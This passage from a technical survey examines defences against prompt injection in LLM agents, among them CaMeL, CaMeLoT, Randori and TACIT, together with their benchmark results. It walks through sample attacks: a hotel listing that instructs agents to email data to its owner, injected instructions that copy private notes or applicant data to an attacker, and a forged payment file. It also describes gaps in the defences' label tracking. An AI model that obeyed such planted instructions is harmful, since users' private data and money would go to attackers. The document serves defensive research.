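| AgentDojo | 26% | 27% | 64.5% | 63.4% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 97% | 93% | Not reported | Not reported |

The gains varied widely between tasks. Quasar could group approvals in only 57% of the AgentDojo tasks, and in those it cut approvals by 44%. The gains were far larger on the research questions because their programs make many independent calls, as the hotel script does. Quasar solved about as many tasks as Python, and its AgentDojo score rose to 67.7% when the model could correct its script after a compiler error.

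The approval and run-time figures cover only programs that ran without errors. The approval figures also count requests without measuring how carefully people read them. A user may approve a group of 30 calls without noticing a bad one, and Mell and colleagues didn't test this. Rejecting a group stops the program, but the calls in earlier groups have already run.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), makes fewer demands on the user. It builds on a proposal by Willison from 2023 to split the agent between two models, so that the one that decides what to do never reads strangers' text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

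1. A privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the plan and calls the tools. It stores their results in variables, which the privileged model doesn't see.
3. When the plan needs to understand a piece of text, it calls a quarantined model. This model has no tools and returns a value of a type that the plan specifies, such as an email address.
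4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people allowed to read it. A value calculated from others depends on their labels.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

For the hotel task, the privileged model could write the following plan, which also leaves out dormitory beds:

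```python
offers = []
for n in range(1, 31):
    hotel = get_hotel_price(f"H{n:02d}")
    private = query_ai_assistant(
        f"Is this a private room? {hotel['description']}", bool)
    if private:
        euros = convert_to_eur(hotel["price"], hotel["currency"])
        offers = offers + [(euros, hotel["name"])]

euros, name = min(offers)
send_email(to="user@example.com", subject="Cheapest hotel",
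           body=f"{name}, {euros:.2f} euros")
```

Suppose H07's description tells AI agents to email all the listings to its owner. The privileged model never reads it. The quarantined model does, but it can't send email, and the interpreter accepts only True or False from it. The owner's influence on each value depends on where the value came from:

| Value | Source | What the owner of H07 can change |
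|---|---|---|
| The recipient's address | The user's request | Nothing |
| `private` | The quarantined model, after reading the listing | True or False |
| `euros` | The listing's price and currency | The amount |
| The email's body | The hotel's name and price | The name and the amount |

A policy that requires the recipient to come from the user would allow this email, even though the owner could still mislead the user through the other three values. A stricter policy could refuse any email whose body contains untrusted text, but then the agent couldn't report the name of any hotel.

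The labels matter because splitting the models doesn't protect the data that moves through the plan. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis, gives an example in which the quarantined model reads the user's private notes along with an email from outside. An instruction in the email gets the model to copy the notes into a reply, which the plan then sends. The attack changes the reply's contents without changing the plan the privileged model wrote. CaMeL labels the reply private because one of its inputs was private, so a policy can block it.

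CaMeL's interpreter is a Python program that runs a subset of Python, so it could have some of the weaknesses of smolagents' interpreter. The hotel owner would find these weaknesses harder to exploit, because he supplies only values, while the code comes from a model that hasn't read his listing.

### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and hides attacks in the data the agent reads. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) summarizes CaMeL's original results as a near-zero attack success rate with task success still high. Later tests show that the results depend heavily on the policies and the model.

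Nikolaou and colleagues ran the 97 tasks without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL solved 49 of them. It blocked at least 17 others, and 22 more failed because the model's plan didn't do what the user wanted. A stronger model would probably write better plans, but better plans wouldn't help when a policy forbids the task.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each, with and without its policies. They combined each task with nine attacks:

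| Model and setting | Tasks solved without attacks | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no policies | 32 of 48 (66.7%) | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2, policies | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5, no policies | 34 of 48 (70.8%) | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5, policies | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 0 of 357 |

The attack column counts only completed runs, and with 16 tasks the success rates are rough. Still, the policies reduced the number of solved tasks by nearly half and stopped only the last few attacks. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool call that the plan would never contain, so fixing the plan in advance was generally enough to stop it. For example, a plan that summarizes recent payments has no call that sends money.

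In the other 47 combinations, the plan contained a call that the attacker could use. Policies matter most there, but these attacks rarely succeeded even without them. That may reflect the attacks used more than the need for policies, because AgentDojo is older than CaMeL and its attacks were probably not written to change the data inside a fixed plan.

Two of the five successful attacks involved a task that asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a loop that could carry out an instruction for any tool, so even though the plan was fixed, whoever controlled the file had as much power as they would over an ordinary agent. With policies on, CaMeL blocked the attack.

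Some tasks can't be made safe without preventing the agent from doing them. If the user asks the agent to book the cheapest hotel by emailing the address in its listing, the address has to come from the hotel's owner, so a policy that accepts only addresses from the user would block the booking.

Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori that deals with this through "endorsement". Before reading any outside data, the model can declare in its plan that a particular untrusted value may be used for a particular purpose, such as the address for a booking. With its policies always on, Randori completed the task in 36 of 48 attempts using GPT-5.2. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay according to a file, and the attacker had replaced the file with a false payment request.

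Besides blocking some tasks, CaMeL requires someone to write a policy for each tool that can do harm, and the version for AgentDojo has 28 of them. It also adds calls to the quarantined model. The hotel plan above makes 30, though one call could cover several listings if the plan asked for a list of answers.

### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL's policies examine one call at a time, as a check on JSON calls would. Suppose the privileged model mistakenly puts `send_email` inside the loop. The user gets 30 emails, and each passes the policy because the recipient is correct. A fixed plan makes it possible to catch the mistake before the first email is sent.

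CaMeLoT, the extension that Nikolaou and colleagues built, turns a plan into a diagram with a state for each step and arrows to every step that could follow. A program called a model checker then tests rules against every path through the diagram. The rules can refer to order, such as "confirm the host before isolating it", or to future steps, such as "every ticket must eventually be closed". If a plan breaks a rule, the checker returns an example of a path that does so, and the model uses it to repair the plan before any of the plan's tools run.

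For loops, CaMeLoT avoids Turing's limit by assuming that the plan could leave the loop after any repetition, including the first, instead of working out how many times it will run. This covers every real execution and some that can't happen, so the checker may reject a safe plan. It could prove that the hotel agent never sends a second email, but not that the agent looked at all 30 hotels.

In one test, Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe plans for a security team's agent, each breaking a different rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified CaMeL caught only the one that involved untrusted data. The comparison favors CaMeLoT by design, since most of the rules concern order or future steps. CaMeLoT can't replace the checks during execution. It could express 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies, and others depend on facts that aren't known until the plan runs, such as who can currently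 read a shared file.

### Holes in the tracking

Policies are only as reliable as the labels they examine. Garby and colleagues found several ways in which CaMeL's labels can be wrong.

When a plan inserts an untrusted value into text, CaMeL treats the resulting text as trusted. The hotel plan builds the email's body this way, from the hotel's name and price, so a policy that checked the body would accept the owner's words as though the privileged model had written them.

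Another involves steps that don't run. Suppose a plan sets a variable to "rich" and changes it to "poor" only if the user's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the change never runs, so the interpreter doesn't label the variable as private. The variable still counts as public, even though its value reveals that the balance isn't low. Researchers have known about this problem since the 1970s.

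When a plan fails, CaMeL sends the error message back to the privileged model, which writes a new plan. The software that manages these attempts runs outside the interpreter and has no labels. Error messages can depend on private or untrusted data, so CaMeL censors them to reduce the risk. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can still reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts could reveal all of it. A plan may also send an email before it fails, and the next plan would then send it again.

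The hotel owner would find the last two hard to exploit because he doesn't write the plans. They matter more if the privileged model is malicious or happens to write a plan that leaks information. Randori avoids the retry problem by letting the model practise on simulated tools before using the real ones. Its interpreter has a computer-checked proof that the labels hold for every program in its language. The proof doesn't cover what an attacker could learn from whether a program finishes.

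CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three CaMeL agents, without policies, to handle a database, send messages and coordinate the work. The user asked the agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a hidden instruction to send the data to an outside email address too.

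The database agent and the coordinator followed their plans correctly. But the coordinator inserted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent's privileged model read the hidden instruction and wrote a plan that also emailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents two channels, one for trusted instructions and one for labelled data. In their tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and never with the new design. The drop from 0.2% to zero is small, so ordinary attacks seldom used this gap. The new design solved fewer tasks, though only slightly fewer with the strongest models.

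### When the plan has to change

In AgentDyn, Li and colleagues tested agents on 60 shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks where the agent discovers necessary steps as it works. For example, a website may require a login or email the agent a one-time code. CaMeL solved none of the tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison, while GPT-4o without any defence solved 53.3%. No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but an agent that completes no tasks also gives attackers few opportunities.

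AgentDyn is a worst case for CaMeL, because every task requires a change of plan and includes a helpful instruction from a third party. AgentDojo is close to the best case, since only 6 of its 97 tasks require a change of plan, by Li and colleagues' count. The hotel comparison resembles AgentDojo's tasks as long as the listings have a known format. If some hotels reply "price on request", the plan fails unless the privileged model wrote it to handle that reply.

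Software development is harder to plan, because a programmer reads an error, changes the code and tries again. *Twin Agent* (2026) describes plan-first designs as less suitable for such work. Browsing is also hard to plan. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) points out that the effect of a click depends on the open page and that many options appear only after earlier clicks. A privileged model can't write a complete plan without information about which actions will be available.

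Some designs don't fix the whole plan in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a version in which the privileged model writes one line at a time and stores results in variables. *Kaer* (2026) starts with a minimal plan and revises it only when a step fails. The reason for the failure may come from an attacker, so the system restricts it before the planner uses it, for instance to a small set of possible values. A hotel agent could learn that a price was missing without reading the owner's explanation.

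### Why free Python doesn't get the same protection

Checking a typical code agent's first script doesn't cover its second, which the model may write after reading the hotel owner's instruction. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) points out that untrusted content can lead the model to add a tool call or a branch to any script it writes after reading that content. If the program is complete before it reads the content, the content can change only the program's data.

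Labels don't solve this. Once a listing enters the model's context, everything the model writes afterwards may depend on it. If the software labels all later scripts as untrusted, its policies will block almost every useful action. If it doesn't, the labels no longer show which scripts untrusted text may have influenced.

General Python also lets scripts act without calling a declared tool, for example by writing files through a data analysis package. CaMeL and Quasar rely on a closed list of ways to affect the outside world. If either system added a tool that runs arbitrary Python, it could check only whether to run that tool.

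An agent can still write new scripts after each result if the language limits what those scripts can do. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents TACIT, a system that uses a safe subset of the language Scala. A script needs a value called a capability to open a file or contact a server, and the compiler rejects any script that uses a capability it doesn't have. The subset also bans the kind of introspection that makes Python hard to restrict. TACIT keeps secret data in a wrapper, and only code without outside effects can work on it.

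The hotel owner could still get the model to write a bad script. A script that tried to read a file without the right capability would fail to compile, but one that misused a permitted email tool would run.

In tests on a project containing secrets, TACIT prevented every leak in 131 trials with each of two models. Without the wrapper, the models avoided leaks in 98.5% and 91.6% of trials. The restrictions did little to reduce performance on ordinary tasks. On simulated customer service tasks, agents writing Scala had success rates 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher than agents using tool calls. On real software bugs, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% with its usual tools.

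Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, take a similar approach in Haskell, another language with strict types. Their example is an agent that builds a bibliography and may save only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The agent can sort and filter entries in code, but a program that saves an invented entry won't compile. A program can also start another agent with its results, and the new agent must follow the same rules or stricter ones.

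Strict policies can stop an agent from completing tasks even when its code is strictly typed. Garby and colleagues report that the Haskell system solved 15 of 21 messaging tasks in AgentDojo without its information-flow policies and 8 with them. CaMeL solved 7 under the same conditions. Zhou and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm flows that a policy would otherwise forbid.

These systems also can't control what an ordinary program does once a script starts it. The compiler can't check the program, so TACIT can only compare the command with a list of approved ones. Trail of Bits found this kind of list unreliable in coding agents, and Odersky and colleagues recommend adding a sandbox where security is critical.
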